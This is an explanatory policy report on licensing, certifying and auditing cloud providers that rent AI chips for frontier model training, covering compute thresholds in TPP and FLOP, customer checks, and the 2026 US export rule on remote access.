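# Licensing and auditing cloud providers that rent out computing power for frontier AI

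## What providers of rented AI compute do and why some want them licensed

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training and running them takes enormous computing power, or compute, and a few companies own most of the specialized chips that supply it. Many AI developers rent those chips over the internet instead of buying them. A company that gives others access to large numbers of AI chips is called a compute provider, or provider.

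Since 2023, AI policy researchers have argued that governments should legally require providers to secure their machines, identify their customers, record how much computing power each customer uses, and turn away those who break the law. If providers needed a license to operate, a government could enforce these duties by refusing or revoking it.

### How a developer rents compute

An AI chip, or accelerator, performs huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Several chips sit in one server, a computer with its own memory and storage. Fast network links join servers into a cluster, so that thousands of chips can share a single job. A data center houses the clusters and supplies their power and cooling. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) expected in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a frontier training run that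 year would occupy tens of thousands of chips, all in one place. Renting is common because few developers can pay for that many chips up front and large operators run them more cheaply than small ones.

Providers usually sell infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer rents raw computing, storage and networking and runs its own software on them. Heim and colleagues' definition of a provider excludes companies that sell only access to finished models. Small customers rent servers by the second or the hour. Larger ones reserve them for days or months, and the largest contracts run for years.

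One of those large contracts is partly public. In February 2026 SpaceX acquired the AI developer xAI, including its Colossus data centers in Memphis, and in May it agreed to rent capacity there to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's stock-market prospectus, which says Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice. Citing the same prospectus, Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois* reports that the contract covers about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, along with storage and networking, and that Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data. The deal has since grown, and IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026) puts the fee at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which it expected to do in December 2026.

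A provider knows a lot about its machines but fairly little about the work customers do on them. It has each customer's name, payment details and internet addresses, though a determined customer can fake many of these. Its billing records show which machines the customer used and for how long, and are hard for the customer to tamper with. It can also measure power draw and the traffic between servers, and some providers log how hard each chip is working. A customer could disguise these patterns, but doing so would probably slow the work down. Providers normally cannot inspect a customer's code or data, because their services are designed to prevent it. A provider can therefore be confident that a customer kept, for example, 30,000 chips busy for two months, and can probably tell that the job was training a model, but it cannot tell what data went into the model or whether the model is dangerous.

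### Who holds the chips

Most of the capacity belongs to the "hyperscalers", the very large technology companies that run data centers around the world. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That figure includes chips the companies use themselves rather than rent out. Meta, for example, had no cloud business as of early 2026 and used its chips for its own models and to choose the posts and advertisements people see.

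The "neoclouds", a tier below the hyperscalers, are newer firms that mainly rent out AI chips. CoreWeave is the largest. Others include Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, and Epoch AI counts at least dozens more. CoreWeave (2026) reported more than 1.7 gigawatts of active power at the end of September, double the figure at the start of the year, and contracts for over 4.6 gigawatts in total. For comparison, OpenAI's fleet across all its suppliers drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

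Resellers rent computing capacity from one company and rent it out to another. Microsoft, one of the largest cloud providers, does this with capacity from neoclouds. A chip may therefore have an owner, a reseller and a user, and the company running the machine may know who the reseller is but not who the user is.

Some AI developers have their own data centers, and the distinction between developers and providers has started to blur. A regulator who classified companies as one or the other at the start of 2026 would have had to revise the classifications by the autumn. The Colossus data center reportedly used less than half its capacity in 2025, and SpaceX now sells the surplus to its competitors. Google, one of the biggest cloud companies, has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026. The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm* reports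 that SpaceX also held talks with Microsoft.

Market shares for the third quarter of 2026 give a rough idea of the sellers' relative size. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) puts Amazon at 26% of world spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft at 19%, Google at 16%, Oracle and Alibaba at 4% each, SpaceX at 3% and CoreWeave at 2%. However, these shares cover every kind of cloud service, and AI-specific services make up only about a third of the market, according to *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (TelecomTV, 2026). Neither the spending shares nor the ownership estimates directly measure how much AI compute each company rents out.

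The data on buyers are better. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025. It gives the estimates in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same peak speed.

| Developer | Compute in use (median estimate) | 90% range | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
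| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its parent company, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented from Amazon and Google; from SpaceX since May 2026 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Its parent company, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its own data centers |

Most of the world's AI compute probably goes to users other than the leading developers, as Epoch AI found in May 2026, though the leading developers' share may rise a good deal within a few years. This mostly makes a licensing scheme easier to run, because nearly all of a provider's customers are too small to matter to frontier AI, and the provider can identify the few that do from its billing records.

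### License, certification, audit and customer checks

A certification is a formal finding that a provider meets a set standard. Unlike a license, it is a condition of doing business only if a law or a buyer makes it one. An audit is an outside examination of whether the provider does what it has promised. In "know your customer" (KYC) checks, a practice that comes from banking, a business establishes who its customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for.

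In one possible scheme, a company that wants to rent out a new cluster of 50,000 chips would first hire an independent assessor, an accredited private firm, to test its security against a published standard. Cloud companies do much the same under FedRAMP, the US program that certifies cloud services for federal agencies. Once certified, the company would apply for a license, and the regulator would require it to check every large customer, keep records of use and report certain events. Auditors would return at intervals to compare the records with the machines, and the regulator would then renew, suspend or withdraw the license.

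Banking offers a precedent for licensing as well as for KYC. A US firm needs a charter as a bank or similar institution to take federally insured deposits. Heim and colleagues suggest that governments could enforce security rules on providers in the same way, by chartering or registering them, or could allow only compliant providers to acquire the chips. They describe their proposal as a conceptual model, not a blueprint.

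### Four roles for a provider

Governments already use private companies to watch over other people's conduct. Airlines must maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding to some people. Heim and colleagues want compute providers to take on comparable roles as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

As a securer, a provider protects what customers keep on its machines. The most valuable item is a model's weights, the numbers produced by training; anyone who copies them has the model. Guards, locks, firewalls and up-to-date firmware help prevent theft. Heim and colleagues judge that a careful provider with careful customers is probably safe from opportunists, but almost certainly not from state-backed hackers. This vulnerability is the strongest argument for making providers meet a higher security standard, since a stolen model harms people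 other than the provider and its customer.

Record keeping requires the least of providers, because they already store most of the information for billing. If an AI system caused serious harm, records of who had rented which machines, and when, could help investigators trace it to its developer. In many cases the provider would hand over these records only when a warrant or a specific law required it, but a government might want providers to report very large training runs without being asked.

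Verification takes more effort. Suppose a law requires developers to notify the government before any training run above a certain size, and a customer says it has trained only several small models. The provider can check this against how its machines were used and flag a mismatch. It cannot answer more detailed questions, such as whether the developer ran a required safety test, without seeing the customer's code and data.

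As an enforcer, the provider could refuse to supply a large cluster until the developer proves that it has notified the government, or could close the account of a customer who broke the rules. Providers routinely close accounts, but shutting off one dangerous model without disrupting the rest of a customer's work is much harder, again because they cannot see which model is running. Heim and colleagues want to keep enforcement separate from verification, because a government might order a cut-off based on its own intelligence, and a violation that a provider finds might deserve only a fine.

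### Why control the renting and not just the chips

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, called such controls necessarily blunt. Once a chip has left the country, the exporting government cannot take it back or control how its owner uses it, and buyers can combine many small shipments into one large cluster. Rented compute, by contrast, stays in the provider's building, where the provider can see how much each customer uses, cap that amount, and end access at any time.

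Being able to cut off a customer is a real advantage over export controls, but it can only stop the next training run. It does nothing about a model that the customer has already finished and copied elsewhere. The advantage therefore depends on somebody noticing the problem while the job is still running, and on the provider having legal authority to act at once. A provider relying on an ordinary exit clause, like the one between SpaceX and Anthropic, would need 90 days.

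Egan and Heim had two purposes, and a scheme designed for one may serve the other badly. One is to keep compute from foreign rivals. When they wrote, a Chinese company could legally rent through the cloud the same chips it was forbidden to import. They opposed a complete ban on such rentals because American firms would lose business and Chinese developers would be pushed toward suppliers that the US government cannot monitor. They preferred to allow small rentals and restrict large ones. The US government has since addressed remote access in an export rule of November 2026. For this purpose, the customer's identity matters most, including that of its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership.

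The other purpose is to oversee dangerous AI development by anyone, including domestic firms. A model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon is dangerous whatever its developer's nationality, so this oversight depends on the size of the training run and the abilities of the model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, handled the two purposes separately. It had providers report large training runs by foreign customers and left domestic developers to report their own. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the customer checks to domestic developers of frontier AI, so that the government could compare a developer's account with its provider's records.

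They acknowledge that a government could misuse the power this extension gives it to look into domestic companies' computing. They would therefore limit the scheme to the handful of corporations that rent at frontier scale, leaving out individuals and small firms. This is reasonable as long as the size threshold stays high, but less so if regulators keep lowering it as smaller training runs become more capable.

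### Developers that supply themselves

One objection to licensing these providers is that some of the most important developers rent little or no computing power. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory presumably run mostly on their parent companies' chips. Others have had close ties to their supplier, as OpenAI had with Microsoft when Heim and colleagues were writing. A scheme that covered only arm's-length rentals would miss much of frontier AI development and give every developer a reason to bring its computing in-house.

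They reply that in-house use should count, and that a technology company should not escape the rules by labeling its computing internal or declining to call itself a customer. Egan and Heim were more tentative the year before, saying it could be desirable for such companies to monitor themselves and keep records, and that the point needed more research.

Counting in-house use formally closes the loophole, but it does not restore the independent check that made providers attractive. An outside provider has its own records, which can contradict the developer's account. When Google checks Google DeepMind, nobody outside the company sees the records. A license would still give the regulator leverage over Google, but outside auditors would have to do the checking.

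OpenAI and Anthropic fit the scheme better, since they own very little of the hardware they use and each now rents from several suppliers. But no single supplier sees all of either company's work, so Heim and colleagues want providers to report in a common format that lets a regulator add up the figures. A provider that depends heavily on one customer also has a strong reason not to find anything wrong with that customer. By Tesla Mag's calculation, Anthropic's fee at the original price would be more than half of what SpaceX's AI division earned from infrastructure and related services in the third quarter of 2026.

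## Deciding which providers need a license

Lawmakers could decide which companies need a license based on the number of AI chips a company owns, the computing power it offers any one customer, the size of the training runs on its machines, its electricity use or its revenue. Chip counts, electricity use and revenue are fairly easy to check but only loosely related to the danger. The size of a training run is more closely related, but nobody can measure it before the run starts.

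### Measuring a cluster in TPP

US export rules already compare chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of binary digits (bits) in the numbers it is processing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the rules, uses TPP to decide which chips to control. The threshold is a TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 for chips that meet a further test, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025).

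An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It performs twice as many 8-bit operations a second, which gives the same TPP. Nvidia advertises speeds twice as high by assuming that half the numbers in a calculation are zeros and can be skipped, but BIS doesn't count that speedup.

The BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license to supply advanced chips to some data centers that serve companies from restricted countries (Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule applies when a data center gives such a company access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP (the sum of the TPP of all the chips). At most 758 H100s fit within that limit, but only 333 of Nvidia's newer B200s do, because each has a TPP of about 36,000.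 If the limit were 758 chips instead, a provider could more than double its computing power by replacing H100s with B200s.

### From chips to training runs

TPP describes how fast a cluster can work. How much it gets done also depends on how long it runs and on utilization, the share of peak speed that a job achieves in practice:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilization × seconds

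A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so 758 H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilization perform

758 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI developers, uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, about 43 times as much. A developer would need about 32,500 H100s to reach that threshold in the same 90 days.

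These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. At 30% utilization the developer would need 43,300 chips, and at 50% only 26,000. The 758 H100s would reach about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP if they ran for a year. Training with 8-bit numbers could in principle double the output of the same chips without changing their TPP. A rule that converts a FLOP threshold into a number of chips therefore has to specify the period, the utilization and the bit length, or providers will pick the values that suit them.

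### What each trigger would cover

| Trigger | Covers | Misses | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | Companies with large clusters, including those that use the chips themselves | Resellers that own no chips | The regulator, from chip makers' sales records and site visits |
| Aggregate TPP available to one customer | Providers that could host a large job, before any job starts | Customers that spread a job over several providers | The provider, from its contracts and network layout; an inspector can confirm it |
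| FLOP used in a training run | Jobs large enough to produce a frontier model | Capable models from efficient runs; jobs split into parts | The developer exactly, the provider approximately |
| Electrical power | Large sites, whoever owns them | Small clusters inside big data centers | The electricity supplier, though it cannot tell AI from other computing |
| Revenue from renting compute | Established commercial providers | In-house computing; new providers with no sales yet | Tax authorities and financial auditors |

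Revenue is probably the worst of these. It would have exempted Meta in early 2026, and SpaceX until it began renting out Colossus.

Power use works better for checking compliance than for deciding who legally needs a license. An H100, including its share of the server and cooling, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts. A group of 758 therefore draws about 1 megawatt, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary data center's other power use. A cluster of 32,500 draws about 45 megawatts, and an electricity supplier would certainly know about a connection of that size. A regulator could compare such connections with its list of license holders and ask about any site missing from the list.

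Egan and Heim chose total FLOP for their proposed customer checks. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can convert a customer's bill into FLOP without seeing its code or data. FLOP has a drawback for licensing, because a provider should be licensed before it hosts a large run. Egan and Heim's scheme suggests a way around this, because it would apply to any service with enough chips to exceed the threshold.

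A law could do the same by converting the FLOP figure into capacity. Over 90 days at 40% utilization, using 16-bit numbers, 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about 51 million aggregate TPP, or 3,250 H100s, and 10^26 FLOP to about 515 million TPP. A provider able to offer that much capacity to one customer would need a license, whoever its customers were. The provider's duty to check or report a particular customer would still depend on the FLOP count. The export rule's threshold of 12 million TPP is far below either figure. That is reasonable when the concern is a customer's nationality, but as a general trigger it would require licenses from many companies that could not host a frontier training run.

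### Why a fixed number ages

Developers keep finding better algorithms and data, so the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that it falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but says the estimates are very uncertain. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) gives a factor of about 4.5 a year for practical tasks such as software engineering, and somewhat less than 3 for the narrower skill of predicting text.

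Suppose a model takes 10^26 FLOP today. Putting those rates into the formula gives the number of H100s that could train an equally capable model in 90 days:

| Fall in compute needed per year | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 32,500 | 10,800 | 3,600 |
| 4.5 times | 32,500 | 7,200 | 1,600 |
| 10 times | 32,500 | 3,300 | 330 |

At the fastest rate, the cluster would fit under the export rule's limit within two years. But the smaller numbers may be too low, because some advances help large training runs much more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. Switching to the Transformer had the same effect as using about 6 times as much compute at 10^15 FLOP and 28 times as much at 10^17. Extrapolating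 to the scale at which its inventors introduced it in 2017 gives about 91 times. If recent advances follow this pattern, a developer with a few hundred chips gains less from them than the averages imply.

Progress has also sped up. An investigation of Anthropic by the independent evaluator METR, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thinks AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of the acceleration. Efficiency estimates from before October 2025 may therefore be too low.

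The 10^26 FLOP threshold is already out of date for at least one leading developer. A note posted by Willison (2025) in March 2025 reported that Anthropic did not consider Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 10^26 FLOP model and expected future models to be much bigger. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Many took far less, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article by IT之家. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) points out that the count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives scores. Anthropic's largest models may still be above the threshold, since Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's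 releases.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a threshold of 10^26 training FLOPs alone could miss some capable models. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that the company has recommended 10^25 for rules on large developers since June 2026. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. If provider licensing followed the same recommendation, the cluster size that triggers a license would fall from 32,500 H100s to 3,250.

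As chips get faster and cheaper, more companies pass any fixed capacity threshold while doing nothing unusual, which gives providers good grounds for asking the regulator to raise it. At the same time, the regulator has a reason to lower it, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability.

Kaplan would rather combine several measures than rely on one limit, including tests of finished models and outside auditors based inside the laboratories. These measures suit rules for developers better than rules for providers, because a provider normally cannot test its customer's model.

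### Reviewing the threshold

Egan and Heim proposed that government and industry review the threshold regularly to keep it from becoming outdated. They suggested starting at the compute used to train models like GPT-4, which outside estimates put at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Only a handful of models would have reached that threshold in 2023. Reviewers could lower it if training becomes more efficient, or raise it if regulation improves or society becomes better able to cope with AI's effects.

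Regular review of the threshold makes planning harder for providers. If the threshold is cut halfway through a long contract, a provider could have to pay for security work that it had not priced in. Lower thresholds also bring in smaller companies. Egan and Heim expected the burden to fall only on businesses that could absorb it, which is less plausible at a threshold of 3,250 chips than at 32,500.

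The regulator needs information that developers prefer to keep secret. McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic gave up some competitive advantage by publishing its training figures, and most laboratories do not publish theirs. Without such figures, a regulator would be revising the threshold based on outsiders' guesses.

Even a well-informed review of the threshold will lag behind gains in efficiency. If efficiency improves by a factor of 4.5 each year, a threshold that was right in January will be 4.5 times too high by the following January. Lawmakers could set an automatic yearly cut that the regulator can cancel if it gives reasons. This would give providers notice and reduce the delay, but it would tie the law to one estimate of how fast efficiency improves, and nobody knows that rate well.

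Any published threshold gives customers a reason to stay just under it. After US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some people split their deposits into smaller ones. Egan and Heim expect developers to try something similar by dividing large projects or buying from several providers. Egan and Heim want each provider to look for single customers posing as several, and to start its checks before a customer reaches the threshold. Providers would have to share information to catch a customer who spreads work across several of them, and US antitrust law may restrict that sharing.

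### Linked sites and resellers

If a law counted each building separately, a provider could put 700 H100s in each of ten buildings and stay under 12 million aggregate TPP in each one. The November rule therefore adds together "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. This is hard to apply because somebody has to know how the sites are connected and which jobs run across them, and a provider can change either.

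Heim and colleagues focus on the legal entity that owns and operates the data centers rather than on the data centers' locations. Ownership is easier to check than network traffic. A license requirement based on ownership should include subsidiaries, or a provider could avoid it by dividing its chips among several companies. The requirement would also cover some firms whose scattered sites could never train a large model together, but those firms could apply for an exemption by showing the regulator that their sites are separate.

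Resellers are harder to classify because they may own no hardware. The November rule covers indirect access through an intermediary, but according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it imposes duties on the companies that supply the chips and those that possess them afterward. A licensing law could instead count all the capacity a company makes available, whether or not it owns the machines.

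Suppose three providers each rent 500 H100s to the same reseller, which offers all 1,500 to one customer. Each provider supplies 7.9 million aggregate TPP, below the 12 million threshold, while the reseller supplies 23.7 million. If the law counted only owned chips, neither the providers nor the reseller would need a license. The customer could certainly use the chips for separate parts of a larger project, though their efficiency on a single training run would depend on the links between the three locations.

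### In-house use and running models

If the license requirement depends on what a provider offers its customers, the law can cover in-house use by treating a company's own AI laboratory as a customer. Heim and colleagues would include some services that manage part of the software for the customer, as long as the customer still has enough freedom to decide what the chips do.

Egan and Heim's scheme concentrates on training and excludes the running of finished models. Providers can probably tell the two apart, but the distinction has become a less useful measure of danger, because reinforcement learning consists largely of running a model on practice tasks and can add a lot of capability. According to IT之家, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140 on Anthropic's internal version of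 a general capability index, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) face the same problem in a proposal to limit the compute that AI companies spend on improving their models. They note that the simplest definition would count everything such a company does. They prefer a narrower one that leaves room for safety research and for outside access to models, but they want it to still work when companies relabel their activities. They would also rather count a harmless activity by mistake than miss a harmful one.

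A license based on capacity can avoid most of this difficulty. The same chips can train a model one month and run it the next, and the provider would need the license either way. The license conditions could be lighter while the provider only ran finished models. Under the November rule, a foreign data center needs new authorization from BIS if it starts using its existing chips to give restricted companies more computing power than the rule allows. A licensing law could likewise require a provider to apply again before renting out its existing chips for large training runs.

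## The legal basis for a license in the United States

No federal law requires a company to have a license to rent out AI chips inside the United States. The nearest equivalent is the BIS rule of November 2026, which covers data centers in other countries and customers with ties to restricted countries. The rule is based on export-control law, which gives the government wide power over chips that leave the country but very little over how companies use chips at home.

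BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it is already in force, but BIS can still revise it in response to public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027. In its press release, BIS (2026) credited the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

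### Who needs a license

Export law covers three kinds of transaction. Sending a chip out of the United States is an export, sending it from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and changing its use or user within a foreign country is an in-country transfer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already required a license for all three when the chips were going to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country.

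The new rule extends the requirement to chips going to a third party's data center if the supplier knows that restricted companies have or will have access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP there. It applies to advanced chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology.

Suppose a server maker sells 1,000 Nvidia B200s to a data center in Japan, which plans to rent 400 of them to the subsidiary of a Chinese company. Those 400 chips have an aggregate TPP of 14.4 million, so the server maker needs a license. The requirement applies to chips destined for such a data center, so it appears to cover all 1,000, not only the 400.

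BIS reviews these applications case by case. This is more lenient than its policy on most shipments of advanced chips to China itself, which face a presumption of denial according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). But the threshold is stricter than the one in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and has now formally repealed. That rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, according to a two-part commentary in National Law Review (2026).

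The threshold applies across linked data centers, even if the link is only digital. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the computing they sell to restricted companies separate from the rest.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether the operator must add up the computing power that different restricted customers use. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s from the same data center, each has access to about 4.7 million TPP and together they have 14.2 million. The data center's suppliers would need a license only if BIS counts the three together. BIS would do well to settle this after the comment period, since operators could now reach opposite answers about the same customers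 depending on how cautious they are.

The rule also covers some rentals to unrestricted companies. In the preamble, which explains the legal text that follows, BIS includes rentals to an unrestricted company that trains models for a restricted one, takes part in training them, or provides models to it. A data center that rents chips to a Singaporean developer may therefore have to ask who the developer's clients are. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects some operators to need new contracts because their existing ones may not entitle them to that information.

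### What a supplier has to find out

A supplier needs a license only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use. In export law, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that the use is occurring or will occur, so a supplier cannot protect itself by choosing not to ask. BIS expects the supplier to collect information about how the foreign data center checks its customers, including whether people or companies from restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of them. The supplier must be able to give this information to BIS.

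If the data center refuses to answer, the refusal is "a red flag that presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'" unless the supplier can resolve it first, according to the rule's wording as quoted in the National Law Review commentary. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) gives the same interpretation. Two other law firms describe the rule differently. Holland & Knight writes that BIS will presume the supplier has knowledge, while A&O Shearman calls the refusal a red flag that the supplier must resolve before going ahead.

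The supplier can therefore rebut the presumption, but must do so before shipping, for example by getting reliable ownership records from another source. If it cannot, it must apply for a license or cancel the sale. The same applies when a data center's operator is willing to answer but does not know enough about its customers.

This gives BIS leverage over foreign providers that it could not easily inspect or fine. A provider that wants the next generation of Nvidia chips has to satisfy its supplier, and the supplier risks penalties if it accepts inadequate answers. This leverage is limited because the supplier sees mostly paperwork describing the checks the data center claims to make, and it has a commercial interest in finding those checks adequate.

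### Changes of use and existing services

If a foreign data center starts serving restricted companies above the threshold after its chips arrive, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer, even though the chips don't move and the operator doesn't change. The operator then needs a license, even if it had no part in importing the chips. WilmerHale notes that BIS made no exception for foreign data centers run by American companies.

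A supplier that ships chips without a license must warn the recipient that a later change to restricted use will need BIS's permission, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). Operators cannot avoid the license requirement by building the chips into foreign-made equipment. Export rules normally exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but anyone who knows of the restricted use cannot claim that exemption.

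Data centers that were already serving restricted companies have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a license. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates the deadline as February 17, 2027. The operator must have the license by then, so one that applied on the first day could still miss the deadline if BIS is slow.

BIS also does not define the "significant volume" of computing power that a data center must provide to be covered by the provision, though A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to assume that anything over 12 million TPP qualifies. WilmerHale says BIS has not identified which prohibition the license would lift. The stated consequence of missing the deadline is "future export restrictions", which would hurt a provider that needs more chips far more than one that already has enough.

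### Recommendation systems

A supplier needs no license if the restricted companies use the computing power only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop or posts on a social network. BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security. They must be designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest content, and anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify. The supplier must also report the arrangement to BIS.

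This exception is hard to police. A large Chinese internet company could rent several thousand chips to rank videos and run a language model on some of them at night. The data center can't see the customer's code, so it would have to rely on the customer's word or on indirect signs, and a supplier would have even less information.

### Countries that newly need licenses

A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any use. BIS believes the risk of smuggling or diversion to restricted companies is unacceptably high in these countries. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. The requirement does not apply when the recipient is an American company or has an American ultimate parent, provided the supplier reports to BIS every month. According to National Law Review, these reports include the parties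 and their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

These reports would be useful to a licensing authority because they are a running record of who has how many chips. At present, BIS will collect them for only five countries and only for American-owned recipients. It will learn about other recipients in those countries from license applications.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is not a sixth country under the new requirement, although Holland & Knight lists it among the countries newly needing licenses. BIS's summary names only the five, and A&O Shearman traces the UAE requirement to a separate rule of July 2026. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that the July rule moved the UAE into a more favored group of countries and named parties there that may receive advanced chips without a license.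 Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes chip access as limited to approved entities, which indicates that others in the UAE still need a license. The November rule preserves that arrangement. Applicants in the UAE also benefit from a presumption of approval.

### Whether BIS has the authority

For years BIS told companies that renting out computing power was not an export. In an advisory opinion on grid and cloud computing, BIS (2009) reasoned that the provider does not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user. BIS (2014) restated that opinion when answering a question about software that customers use online without downloading it. BIS still held this position in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026).

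BIS now calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". Restricted companies already could not buy the chips, and renting them provides the same computing power. BIS can also cite the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind its regulations, which defines an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item within a foreign country. On this view, BIS is regulating chips, as it always has, and the rental matters only as evidence of their end use.

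Critics reply that the statute covers movements and transfers of items, and that no item is transferred when a customer logs in. They can also cite WilmerHale's observation that BIS had lobbied for a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently on the premise that it needed one. Senators who support the bill have taken a similar view. The Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), which announced the bill, acknowledged that the 2018 act does not explicitly address remote access.

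BIS's authority is probably strongest over new shipments, because the chip leaves the country and governments have long refused exports because of what the buyer meant to do with the goods. It is weaker over chips already in a foreign data center, where the only event is a new rental contract. The statute's definition of a transfer helps BIS, but one can reasonably argue that the data center, not its customer, remains the chip's end user. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position without abandoning it, so ordinary cloud services are still outside export law.

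A court may not settle the question soon, because the 2018 act exempts BIS's export controls from the usual procedure for challenging federal regulations. A company might have to argue that BIS had gone beyond the statute altogether, or wait until BIS tried to penalize the company. Most suppliers will probably comply instead, because they need BIS's goodwill for their other licenses.

### The Remote Access Security Act

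The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) shows that the bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, brought it up under a fast procedure requiring a two-thirds majority. The bill would let BIS control remote access, as it already controls exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and would let it issue licenses and impose penalties for remote access.

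The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. The definition covers negligent as well as deliberate access. It does not require the chips to be abroad, and Latham & Watkins (2026) describes the bill as giving BIS authority over remote access to items in the United States.

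This would be a large extension, because the November rule does not cover American data centers. Chips installed in Texas have not been exported, as the National Law Review commentary explains, so the rule does not prevent a Chinese company from renting 10,000 of them there. The same company could not rent 800 H100s in Japan unless someone obtained a license. This difference makes little sense if the aim is to keep computing power from Chinese developers. Most likely, BIS went as far as it thought the existing statute would allow.

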